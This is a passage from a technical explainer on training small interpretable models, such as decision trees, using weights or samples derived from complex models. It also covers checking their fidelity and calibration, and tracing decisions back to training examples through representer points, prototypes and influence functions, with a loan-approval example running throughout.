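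SRatio never came second, but its gains were modest. On the Musk data, where the task is to recognise molecules that smell of musk, the tree's error fell from 4.49% to 3.89%, removing roughly one error in seven or eight. In some comparisons, including on the ovarian cancer data, it brought no gain. Dhurandhar and colleagues also searched a range of values for SRatio's cap. Plain confidence weighting has no such setting, so part of the difference could come from the extra tuning.

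On CIFAR-10, SRatio raised the smallest network's accuracy to 77.23%, 4.1 points higher than with equal weights. ProfWeight had gained 3.4 points with averaged weights and 4.4 with learned ones, so most of the improvement did not require dividing by the simple model's confidence. The division seems to help a little, and SRatio's clearest practical advantage is that it works with tree ensembles.

### The same score in later work

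The logarithm of SRatio's ratio is a difference between two losses:

log wᵢ = simple model's loss − complex model's loss

Strictly, the second term is the loss at the complex model's average score. For application C, the difference is 3.00 − 0.51, or about 2.5. A cap of 5 on the ratio is equivalent to a cap of 1.6 on the difference.

Later researchers have used this kind of difference, which they call "learnability", to choose training data for large models. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes a version that compares a model with a copy of itself trained on the full dataset. An instance that is uncertain only because its label is noisy scores low, since training does not reduce its loss much. This version requires an additional training run and evaluating every instance with both models.

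*Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods used reference models no larger than the model in training. One reason was to limit computation. Another was the concern, also raised in SRatio about cases like C, that examples a large model learns easily might be unlearnable for a small one. The paper still argues for larger references, because choosing data with them is an implicit form of distillation. *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026) goes further by steering an image generator towards pictures that the current model gets wrong and the reference gets right.

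These methods seek out large differences, while SRatio discards the largest. Both choices can make sense, because the models being trained differ. A neural network that is still training may later learn examples it now gets wrong, and the newer methods can score data against the network's current state. SRatio computes its weights once, for a tree whose size is fixed.

### Why a small model may need a different sample

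SRatio and ProfWeight's averaging rule use a fixed formula to turn confidence scores into weights. Another approach tries many training samples to see which produces the best small model. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models*, start from the observation that the best training sample for a small model may be distributed differently from the test cases. They later call this the small-model effect.

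Their explanation is that the algorithms that build models may not find the best model of a given size. An ordinary decision-tree algorithm chooses the best test for the top of the tree, then the best test for each branch, and never looks more than one step ahead. A tree with five levels of tests has room for 32 endpoints, but the algorithm may produce far fewer, so the tree it finds can be worse than the best tree of that size. Changing the sample can push the algorithm towards better tests. In an invented two-dimensional example, a five-level tree scored 63.58% when trained on the original data and 71.87% when trained on a modified sample.

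The score in that example is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of cases with that label that the model finds. The experiments on real data use macro F1, which averages this score over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

This reason for weighting differs from ProfWeight's, which gives hard cases little weight because a small model cannot fit them. If Ghose and Ravindran are right about the cause, an algorithm that searched every small tree for the best score would gain little from a new sample, since it would not miss good trees. That would be a good test of their explanation, but they do not run it.

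### Density trees

Searching directly over all possible samples is too hard. The first version of the method described a distribution over the features with 4d + 1 numbers for d features, or 217 for a dataset with 54 features. Ghose and Ravindran reduce this to eight using what they call a density tree.

A density tree is a decision tree with no limit on its size. Each endpoint covers a rectangular region of the feature space. The tree needs many small rectangles to follow a slanted or curved boundary between two labels, so small rectangles show where the labels change. The sampler is more likely to pick a rectangle with a shorter diagonal. Volume would be a poor measure of size, because halving every side of a region with 50 features divides its volume by 2⁵⁰ but its diagonal only by 2.

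A boundary that runs exactly parallel to an axis produces no small rectangles, so the researchers grow several density trees on slightly distorted copies of the data. Some boundaries, such as the edge of a tiny cluster, are not worth fitting with a small model, so the sampler can also draw from higher levels of the density tree, where the regions are larger and minor boundaries have not yet appeared. Another parameter sets how much of the sample comes directly from the original data.

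On 13 public datasets, the largest relative improvement for decision trees ranged from 0.76%, on phishing websites, to 181%, on Connect Four positions. Most of the best results came from very shallow trees. As the trees approached the depth at which an unrestricted tree did best, the search took more of the sample from the original data. The search was not programmed to do this, so this is fairly direct evidence that the ideal sample depends on the size of the model.

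### Sampling by an oracle's uncertainty

A second paper replaces the density tree with any accurate model that outputs probabilities. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, call this complex model the oracle. They measure its uncertainty about an instance from the probabilities of its two favourite labels:

uncertainty = 1 − (highest probability − second-highest probability)

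An application with probabilities of 0.60 for "approve" and 0.40 for "refuse" has an uncertainty of 0.80, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 has an uncertainty of 0.02. Unlike ProfWeight and SRatio, this score doesn't depend on the recorded label, so a mislabelled application gets the same score as a correctly labelled one with the same features. The scores also don't change the proportions of labels among identical cases, although the researchers' code separately balances the labels during training.

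The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets. Train the oracle on the training set and calibrate its probabilities.
2. Compute the uncertainty of each training instance and spread the values evenly between 0 and 1 without changing their order.
3. Let an optimiser propose values for seven parameters, which together describe a sample.
4. Draw that sample from the training set, with repeats allowed, and train the small model on it.
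5. Measure the small model's macro F1 on the validation set, averaged over three draws.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget of iterations runs out, then keep the small model with the best validation score and test it once.

Five of the seven parameters describe a curve that gives the probability of the sampler picking an instance at each level of uncertainty. The curve is a mixture of beta distributions, which are flexible shapes defined between 0 and 1, and it can have peaks anywhere in that range. The sixth parameter is the sample size, and the seventh is the share of the sample drawn evenly from the original data.

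The optimiser uses Bayesian optimisation. It builds a statistical model of how the validation score depends on the parameters, uses that model to choose the next values to try, and updates it with each result. This suits the problem because a decision tree has no gradient to follow, scores vary from draw to draw, and each trial requires training a model.

### The gains, and where they stop

Ghose and Ravindran took 10,000 instances from each of the same 13 datasets and trained decision trees and small linear models, with boosted trees and random forests as oracles. The table gives the relative improvement in macro F1, averaged over three runs, for decision trees of different depths with boosted trees as the oracle.

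| Dataset | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover type, 7 labels | 146.18% | 51.83% | 5.68% | 0.00% |
| Faults in electric motors, 11 labels | 0.02% | 81.85% | 19.33% | 0.69% |
| Printed letters, 26 labels | 3.55% | 24.10% | 28.24% | 1.99% |
| Handwritten digits, 10 labels | 12.94% | 3.66% | 5.86% | 0.07% |
| Non-coding RNA, 2 labels | 0.51% | 1.41% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
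| Phishing websites, 2 labels | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.42% | 0.00% |

The gains almost disappear by depth 10. A deep tree can make up for a poor test near the top with more tests further down, so a special sample has less to correct. A tree with a single test can be too small to benefit. It has only two endpoints, so it can output only two of the eleven motor faults, whatever the sample. The datasets with two labels gain little at any of these depths, so a lender whose labels are "approve" and "refuse" may also gain little.

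As the models grow, the gains last longer in linear models than in trees, because one more term adds less capacity than one more level of a tree. On the motor data with a random forest as the oracle, the improvement was 248% with one term and 87% with fifteen. On a dataset of vehicle sounds, a linear model with two terms matched an ordinary one with twelve.

These percentages are not comparable to SRatio's, although they look far more impressive. They are relative improvements, often from a very low starting point. The researchers also set zero as the lowest improvement they report, reasoning that the search can always return to the original data. But a sample that does best on the validation set can still do worse than the original data on the test set, so gains of a fraction of a percent probably mean nothing.

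A new sample could also improve macro F1 simply by including more instances with rare labels, which ordinary training may neglect because it counts every instance equally. A follow-up by one of the researchers provides evidence against this being the whole explanation. In *Data Selection*, Ghose (2022) balanced the labels for ordinary random forests of two to ten trees, and learned sampling still improved on them across five datasets (p = 1.44 × 10⁻¹¹). The same strategy improved trees that explain clusters and classifiers that compare new cases with a few stored examples. The tests were small, with 1,000 to 3,250 instances per dataset, and Ghose had picked the clustering datasets because ordinary trees were known to do badly on them. The paper leaves a theory of why the strategy works to future work.

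A task of predicting which of 18 nationalities a surname comes from shows what the gain can look like in a model that people read. The oracle was a neural network that processed the name letter by letter, and the small model was a decision tree that could only test whether certain sequences of one to three letters were present. With three levels, the ordinary tree classified a name as Polish if it contained a "k" and no "v". This caught 86% of the Polish names (recall), but only 3% of the names it classified as Polish were Polish (precision). The tree trained on the learned sample required "ski" and excluded names with "b" or "kin". Its precision was 25% and its recall 21%, which raised F1 for Polish from 5.8% to 23.1%. Most people would find the second rule more sensible, even though it misses most Polish names and accepts the English name Skipper.

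### Why uncertain cases alone are not enough

One alternative to the search is to train only on the instances near a boundary, on the assumption that they are the informative ones. Active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the cases that people should label next, often takes this approach. A known weakness of the approach in active learning is that a model trained on few labels can make wrong predictions with high confidence in a region it has never sampled. An oracle trained on all the labels doesn't have this problem.

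Ghose and Ravindran therefore tested a strong version of uncertainty sampling. They sorted the training instances by the oracle's uncertainty and added them ten at a time, starting with the most uncertain. They trained a small model after each step and kept the one with the best validation score. With 6,000 training instances, this produced 600 samples, the last of which was the complete training set.

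Learned sampling did better than uncertainty sampling in 91% of the comparisons for linear models and 73% of those for trees. These figures use whichever of the two oracles gave the more favourable result in each comparison, which a developer could not know in advance. With boosted trees as the only oracle, learned sampling won 74% of the time for linear models and 52% for trees. Ties are not counted as wins, and they are common among deeper trees, where neither method improves anything. Even allowing for ties, the advantage for trees is smaller than the 73% figure suggests. On a dataset of ground vibrations from vehicles, learned sampling never beat uncertainty sampling for linear models with boosted trees as the oracle.

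The curves the search found usually peaked at both ends, so the samples mixed very uncertain instances with very certain ones. The loan archive illustrates a possible reason. If officers nearly always refuse when debt payments exceed 40% of income, the most uncertain applications are those close to 40%, and among them the debt ratio does little to predict the decision. A tree trained only on these might put months in the job at the top, which would be useful for the borderline cases and bad for all the others. Adding applications with debt ratios of 10% and 70% lets the algorithm detect how important debt is.

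A small model also cannot follow every boundary. The validation score shows which ones are worth one of the tree's few tests because it measures the effect on the small model, whereas the oracle's uncertainty is high at every boundary, including the unimportant ones. The validation score also helps with the disagreement over whether simple models should learn from easy or hard cases. In these experiments, the best mixture varied between datasets and model sizes, so a fixed preference for either would often have been wrong.

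The comparison with density trees was closer. With the better oracle for each comparison, the new method won 81% of the comparisons for linear models and 67% for trees. With boosted trees as the only oracle, it won 47% of the comparisons for trees. A developer who wants a readable tree and has no complex model available loses little by using a density tree.

### Choosing a scheme

Some of the options work only with certain complex models. ProfWeight needs a neural network's inner layers and its training data. SRatio suits boosted trees and random forests. If the complex model belongs to another company and returns only probabilities, a developer can still weight by its final confidence, use SRatio with a single version of the model, or treat it as an oracle.

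The methods also differ greatly in how often the simple model has to train.

| Method | What it needs from a complex model | Trainings of the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Final-confidence weights | Its score for the correct label | 1 |
| ProfWeight, average | Inner layers of a neural network | 2 |
| SRatio | Scores for the correct label, ideally from several versions | 1, plus 1 for each cap tried |
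| Density-tree sampling | Nothing | Up to 9,000 |
| Oracle sampling | Probabilities for all labels | 9,000 in the surname example |

The last two figures come from budgets of 3,000 iterations with three draws per iteration. If a shallow tree takes a tenth of a second to train, training 9,000 of them takes 15 minutes, which is manageable. For a small image network that takes an hour to train, the same search would take about a year. There is no widely accepted rule for when to stop such a search, and Ghose chose budgets of 1,000 to 3,000 iterations after a limited number of trials.

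Simpler formulas are better suited to small datasets. A search that compares thousands of models on one validation set will partly favour models that score well by chance. With 2,000 validation cases and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. With 60 cases it is about 5 points, and the best of several thousand scores could easily be due more to chance than to a better sample. SRatio chooses among far fewer candidates, though a lender with a small archive should still use cross-validation to select the cap. The lender should also score each application with a copy of the complex model that did not train on it, because those scores are likely to vary more than scores from a model that did.

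Nobody seems to have compared SRatio with learned sampling on the same data, so a developer with enough data and a tree that trains quickly has reason to try both. The shuffling test that Gu and colleagues applied to confidence weights would be a useful control for each method. The developer would shuffle SRatio's finished weights among the instances and retrain once, and for learned sampling would shuffle the oracle's uncertainty scores and repeat the whole search with the same budget. If the shuffled version does as well on the test set, the complex model did not improve the result.

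## Checking what a reweighted simple model explains

A weighted tree fully explains the lender's decisions only if the lender uses the tree to make them. If the lender still uses the complex model, the tree only approximates that model, and the lender has to measure the tree's fidelity to it.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using the simple model for the parts of the data where it nearly matches the network, and the network for the rest. A lender who did this would need to record which model decided each application.

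### How much accuracy reveals about fidelity

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures fidelity on a stated distribution of inputs, without using the correct labels. The lender can run both models on the same recent applications and count how often their outputs match.

Accuracy is no substitute for this count. In the chip factory, the network was right about 91.2% of the test wafers and the weighted tree about 87.3%. These figures limit how often the two can disagree:

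- The network is right and the tree wrong on at least 91.2 − 87.3 = 3.9% of the wafers, and there they must disagree. They disagree on no others if the tree makes all of the network's errors, with the same wrong labels.
- The models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The network is wrong about 8.8% of the wafers and the tree about 12.7%, so they disagree on at most 21.5%. They reach that figure if they never err on the same wafer.

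For two models with accuracies a and b, the general rule is

|a − b| ≤ disagreement ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

The weighted tree's fidelity is therefore between 78.5% and 96.1%, so it disagrees with the network on 3.9% to 21.5% of the test wafers. With about 30,000 test wafers, that is 1,170 to 6,450 disagreements. The ordinary tree, at 74.3% accuracy, must disagree with the network on 16.9% to 34.5%. These ranges overlap, so the accuracies don't prove that weighting brought the tree closer to the network.

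High fidelity does not guarantee accuracy either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a linear model to copy a neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The copy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs accounted for 78% of their variation.

Average fidelity can also hide poor agreement on the cases that matter most. *AtomEx* (2026) uses small scorecards as stand-ins for an image classifier, such as one that decides whether a photograph shows a beagle. Agreement was about 99% on a test set made up mostly of unrelated images, but fell to between 51% and 80% for rejected images close to the classifier's decision boundary, though there were only 18 of these. When the scorecard accepts an image that the classifier rejects, the scorecard's explanation accounts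 only for its own error. A lender should therefore measure fidelity separately for different groups and for borderline applicants, who are also likely to ask for reasons. In an experiment on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of incomes. The linear copy accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs in that range, compared with 29% in the poorest tenth.

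A simple model can agree with the complex model on every input and still use different features. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a simple model can use race to reproduce the outputs of a model that doesn't use it.

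A lender who needs a stand-in for the complex model should train it on that model's outputs. ProfWeight and SRatio both train on the officers' labels instead. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), algorithms that search for the best tree of a given size can learn from the complex model's outputs without modification. If the complex model is a random forest or boosted trees, an algorithm can build a single tree that gives the same output for every possible input, but that tree may be too large to read.

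### Probabilities after weighting

A lender also has to correct the probabilities that a weighted tree reports. Suppose one endpoint contains four approved applications with a weight of 0.95 each and six refused ones with a weight of 0.30 each. The tree reports the weighted share of approvals:

(4 × 0.95) / (4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.30) = 3.8 / 5.6 ≈ 68%

The officers in fact approved 40% of these applications.

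The lender can fix this by keeping the tree's tests, sending the instances through it again with equal weights, and recounting the labels at each endpoint. Instances that the tree did not train on are better for this if the lender has enough of them. At this endpoint, the recount also changes the tree's output from "approve" to "refuse". With the tests fixed, choosing the majority label at each endpoint gives the fewest errors on the instances counted, so it seems sensible to use the weights to choose the tests and the ordinary counts to choose the labels. An exception would be an endpoint where many of the recorded refusals are typing errors, because the 40% would then be the misleading figure.

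Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured a related effect in random forests and boosted trees on five datasets, using expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The error was 0.052 with ordinary training and 0.058 when instances with the rarer label had larger weights. Discarding instances with the common label until both labels were equally frequent raised it to 0.186. Discarding also raised the F1 score for the rare label from 0.530 to 0.555, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the worse calibration. Adding artificial instances of the rare label gave a calibration error of 0.061, which recalibration on held-out data reduced to 0.021.

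Class weights did little harm in that study, but confidence weights can do more because they also favour the more common label among similar cases. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) uses a formula to recover the original probabilities from a model trained with class weights. Confidence weights are harder to undo this way because the ratio between the weights of approvals and refusals differs from one endpoint to the next, so it is simpler to recount the approvals and refusals at each endpoint.

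### Groups, repeated runs and validation data

In an archive about people, many of the hard instances that get low weights may belong to the same group. For example, officers may judge self-employed applicants by bank statements that the archive does not contain, so a network would predict those decisions poorly and the applications would get low weights. If self-employed people make up 10% of the archive and have an average weight of 0.45, against 0.90 for everyone else, they contribute about 5% of the total weight. The tree's accuracy could then fall from 80% to 70% for them but rise from 80% to 84% for everyone else, which would raise overall accuracy to 82.6%.

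Confidence weights favour the more common label, so they can also reinforce a bias that officers applied consistently. If officers refused 8 of 10 applicants from one district, and the network's scores match those shares, refusals make up 94% of the district's weight. The lender should compare average weights between groups, and each group's error rate before and after weighting. With SRatio, it should also check whose applications exceed the cap and drop out. The ProfWeight experiments used photographs and wafers, so they don't show how weighting affects groups of people.

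The tree may also depend on randomness in training. Retraining the network from another random starting point gives slightly different scores and therefore different weights, and a small change in the weights can alter the test at the top of the tree and everything below it. To check for this, the lender can repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the trees' outputs for the same applications. Comparing the diagrams is less informative, because trees that look different can give the same output for every application. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) reports a substantial number of trees with identical decision logic among the near-optimal trees for four datasets. If the outputs vary from run to run, the path still explains how the chosen tree decided, but it is weak evidence of why officers generally refuse people.

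All these comparisons need validation and test data that keep the original distribution, as Ghose and Ravindran's did. Weighting the test data too would make the tree look better than it is. In the earlier archive of 100 applications, the debt test makes 12 errors, so it is 88% accurate. If the hard applications are given a weight of 0.25, the errors add up to 4.5 out of a total weight of 85, and the same tree appears almost 95% accurate.

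### The argument for using a readable model outright

Rudin argues against using stand-ins for high-stakes decisions at all, because one with perfect fidelity would make the complex model unnecessary, and one that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. The second objection is weaker, since a lender can compare the two outputs for each applicant and withhold the explanation when they differ. The more serious objection seems to be that a stand-in can get the same output from other features, as in the COMPAS example, which this check would not detect.

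The argument also depends on readable models being accurate enough to replace complex ones. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable, especially when the data is structured and has meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, more than half of all forms would contain an error if clerks mistyped 1% of the entries. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, readable models performed as well as complex ones.

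Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. When the data allow many different models in this set, at least one is probably interpretable. The argument is plausible but doesn't guarantee that an interpretable model exists, and finding one may be difficult. Rudin also proposes two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would prohibit a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

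Critics mostly dispute how far the preference for readable models should extend. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020) accepts it for simple structured data, but objects that some of the most valuable medical uses of machine learning involve images and other complex data. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) discusses the view that an opaque tool is acceptable once it has proved reliable and beneficial, as is a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows theoretically that requiring an interpretable model can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the problem.

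*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Predictors built from explanations of the black box performed almost as well as the black box itself, which the paper presents as support for combining a black box with explanations. But such a predictor can perform well without using the features that the black box used, so this result does not answer Rudin's COMPAS objection.

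Rudin and colleagues' *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. Weighting is meant for models of this size.

### Does better search make weighting unnecessary?

Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018. The chip-factory experiment made this kind of comparison. CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses each split by its immediate effect, without considering later splits. When a greedy tree does badly, it is hard to tell whether no tree of that size could do better or the algorithm missed a better one.

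Newer algorithms search whole trees for the one that minimises

share of errors + λ × number of endpoints

With λ = 0.01, an extra endpoint has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal trees with CART on 109 datasets with two labels each. With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. Without a depth limit, CART was slightly more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. On three large datasets, more training data did not close the gap at equal depth.

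Slow computation used to be the main obstacle. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a poor choice does the most harm, and initially chooses greedily further down. On bicycle-rental data, it took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for an earlier optimal method, and was almost as accurate.

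If greedy search causes the small-model effect, as Ghose and Ravindran suspect, better search should provide at least some of the benefit of learned sampling. Weights could still help on new cases by steering the search away from accidental patterns, or by passing on what a complex model learned from data not used to train the tree. But van der Linden and colleagues found that optimal trees of well-chosen size handle wrong labels in artificial data better than CART does, so weights may have less to correct.

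The average gains from optimal search are much smaller than the 13 points that ProfWeight added in the chip factory. The two figures come from very different problems, though, and 5,104 measurements per wafer would be hard for most optimal methods to handle. A fair test would train greedy and optimal trees on the same data, each with and without weights. No published study seems to have done this, but it is possible because the algorithm in *Fast Optimization of Weighted Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) accepts instance weights. A complex model can also guide the search without any weights. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses one to pick candidate thresholds and the size of the tree, and in many cases the resulting trees match the complex model's accuracy. For an archive with a few dozen features, it makes sense to try a near-optimal tree first, because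 it takes seconds and needs no confidence scores.

Other algorithms return many good trees instead of one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four with only 20 features, and proposes a faster approximation to handle searches this large. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point. On FICO's home-equity credit data, the approximate method of Babbar and colleagues found 542 trees, 528 of which were within 0.01 of the best score. A lender could choose the tree that makes most sense to its officers, or the one that makes the fewest errors on self-employed applicants.

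The list includes only trees that use the thresholds the algorithm considers. Many methods first group incomes and other numbers into a few bands. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with the original numbers and shows that using coarse bands can leave out many good trees and some important features.

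## Tracing a decision back to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training instance contributed to one of a finished model's outputs, and these weights are the explanation. A lender could use them to find the past applications that contributed most to a particular refusal. ProfWeight, SRatio and learned sampling also weight training instances, but they do so to train a better small model.

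### Outputs that are sums over past cases

Some models compute their outputs directly from past cases, so there is nothing to estimate. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the whole archive, finds, say, the five past applications most similar to the new one and outputs their majority label. If officers refused four of the five, those five applications and the rule for measuring similarity fully explain the output "refuse". Kernel methods, such as support vector machines, can draw on many more of the stored applications. Apart from a constant, they compute a label's score as

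score(x) = α₁ × k(x₁, x) + α₂ × k(x₂, x) + … + αₙ × k(xₙ, x)

The kernel k measures how similar two cases are, and training sets the coefficient αᵢ of each past application.

A neural network does not store its training instances, but Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that its scores can take the same form. The last layer computes a label's score as θ · f(x), where f(x) is the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce for a case and θ holds the label's parameters. The proof requires a penalty λ‖θ‖² during training, and training has to continue until the gradient of the penalised loss is zero:

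(1/n) × Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) + 2λθ = 0

Here sᵢ is the slope of instance i's loss as the label's score changes. Solving for θ gives

θ = Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −sᵢ / (2λn)

so the score of a new case is the sum of αᵢ × f(xᵢ) · f(x) over the training set.

Under cross-entropy, sᵢ for an instance's own label is its confidence score minus 1. An application that the network fits perfectly therefore contributes nothing, whereas ProfWeight would give it the largest weight. Suppose 2λn equals 1. A past refusal with a confidence score of 0.9 has a coefficient of 0.1 for "refuse". A past approval for which the network gives "refuse" a probability of 0.3 has a coefficient of −0.3. If their dot products with the new applicant are 5 and 4, the refusal raises the score for "refuse" by 0.5 and the approval lowers it by 1.2.

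Yeh and colleagues call training examples that lower a score inhibitory. These examples can reveal things that a list of similar cases would miss. In one case, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes with other animals but were labeled as the other animal.

If a lender's network was trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues' method retrains only the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the network's existing outputs. On CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the correlation between the sum and the network's outputs was almost 1.

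However, the sum takes the features f(x) as given. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which use the whole model. A past application may have helped the earlier layers learn to detect unstable incomes and still contribute almost nothing to the sum. Subtracting an application's term also doesn't show what the network would have done without that application, because retraining would change the other coefficients too.

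### Prototypes describe the data

A lender could also show a few typical past applications. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, present an algorithm that picks a small number of real instances as prototypes and gives each one a weight. The weights cannot be negative, which makes them easier to compare. The algorithm looks for prototypes and weights w that maximise

w · μ − ½ wᵀKw

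Each entry of μ is a candidate's average similarity to the whole dataset, so typical candidates score well. K contains the similarities between candidates, and the term containing K penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

Suppose candidates A, B and C have average similarities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. A and B are near duplicates, with a similarity of 0.9, while A and C have a similarity of 0.1. Each candidate's similarity to itself is 1.

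1. ProtoDash picks A, which has the highest average similarity, and gives it a weight of 0.60.
2. It computes how much each remaining candidate could still add. For B this is 0.55 − 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.01, and for C it is 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24.
3. It picks C, although B is more typical, and recalculates both weights, which become 0.58 and 0.24.

The algorithm repeats the last two steps until it has enough prototypes. A slower version refits the weights for every candidate before choosing one, and Gurumoorthy and colleagues found its results almost indistinguishable from ProtoDash's.

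ProtoDash can pick prototypes from one dataset to represent another without using a model. If the second dataset is a single new applicant, the first prototype is the most similar past application. A loan officer may find that comparison useful. But if two models decided the applicant's case differently, ProtoDash would return the same prototypes for both, so the prototypes cannot explain why either model decided as it did.

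### The influence function

The influence function measures how a model changes when one instance counts slightly more in the weighted loss. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a convenient example because it is a model with a single parameter, θ. It minimises the average of the losses ½(θ − z)² over the four numbers, which gives θ = 4. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss of the 10. At the new minimum the slope is zero:

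(θ − 4) + ε(θ − 10) = 0, so θ = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

At ε = 0, θ rises at a rate of 6 per unit of ε. Each number started with a weight of ¼ in the average, so removing the 10 means setting ε to −¼. The influence-function estimate is based on a constant rate, which gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, but the actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

The prediction falls short because the rate is not constant. As the 10 loses weight, each remaining number makes up a larger share of the total weight. With n numbers, the formula predicts (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% here and 99.9% with 1,000 numbers.

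The same steps work for a model with many parameters. Let g be the gradient of the instance's loss, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The Hessian measures how steeply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Differentiating the condition that the slope is zero gives

change in θ per unit of ε = −H⁻¹g

For the mean, g is 4 − 10 = −6 and H is 1, which again gives 6. To get the effect on one output, multiply by the gradient of the new case's loss:

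change in the new case's loss if the instance is removed ≈ (1/n) × g_newᵀ H⁻¹ g

If the lender uses "refuse" as the new applicant's label, a positive result means that removing the past application would make the model less confident in the refusal.

Influence differs from similarity mainly because of the Hessian. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7. When they included it, many of the 7s were harmful, because the model treated them as so different from the test image that training on them made it less likely to label that image a 7.

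A large network's Hessian is too big to write out, since a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead compute the product H⁻¹g_new iteratively, without forming H. They do this once per new case, and each training instance then needs only a dot product. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of digits, the predicted changes for the 500 most influential images closely matched the actual changes after removing each one and retraining.

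### Why the gap grows in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, but neither is usually true of a deep network. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the resulting gap into five parts.

Three of the five parts account for most of the error. Retraining starts from random parameters and may end at a different solution that fits the data equally well, while the formula describes a small movement away from the current solution. The Hessian often has no usable inverse, so researchers add a constant to its diagonal, known as damping, which acts like a penalty for moving away from the current parameters. Developers also usually stop training early, so a retrained network differs partly because it trained for longer, regardless of the missing instance. The other two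 parts are the straight-line approximation, which caused the whole error for the mean, and the approximate solution of the equations. In most of the networks that Bae and colleagues tested, these two were at least ten times smaller.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions quite accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. This function describes what happens if the trained network moves away from fitting one instance while a penalty keeps its other outputs and its parameters close to their original values. Koh and Liang's successful test on a small image network was closer to this than to retraining from scratch, since they continued training from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps after removing each instance.

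A lender can therefore use the list to support a statement such as "the current network's refusal depends heavily on its fit to these applications", but the list is much weaker evidence for "we would have approved you if these applications had not been in our archive".

### What the approximations for language models leave out

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) also treats the proximal response as the target, because large models violate the classical assumptions. Their size requires further shortcuts. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), researchers usually replace the Hessian with a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which ignores the curvature of the network's own outputs. K-FAC, a common method, then breaks this matrix into small factors for each layer, which leaves out interactions between layers. Gradient similarity, which requires the least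 computation, omits the Hessian. Researchers also often compress the gradients and score only a sample of the training data.

The standard formula also uses only the final parameters, so it cannot account for when the model saw an instance. Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) compared their estimates with the true effect of leaving an instance out of one training step. It found that existing methods assumed plain gradient descent even when the model had been trained with AdamW, the usual optimiser today, which rescales each parameter's step according to past gradients.

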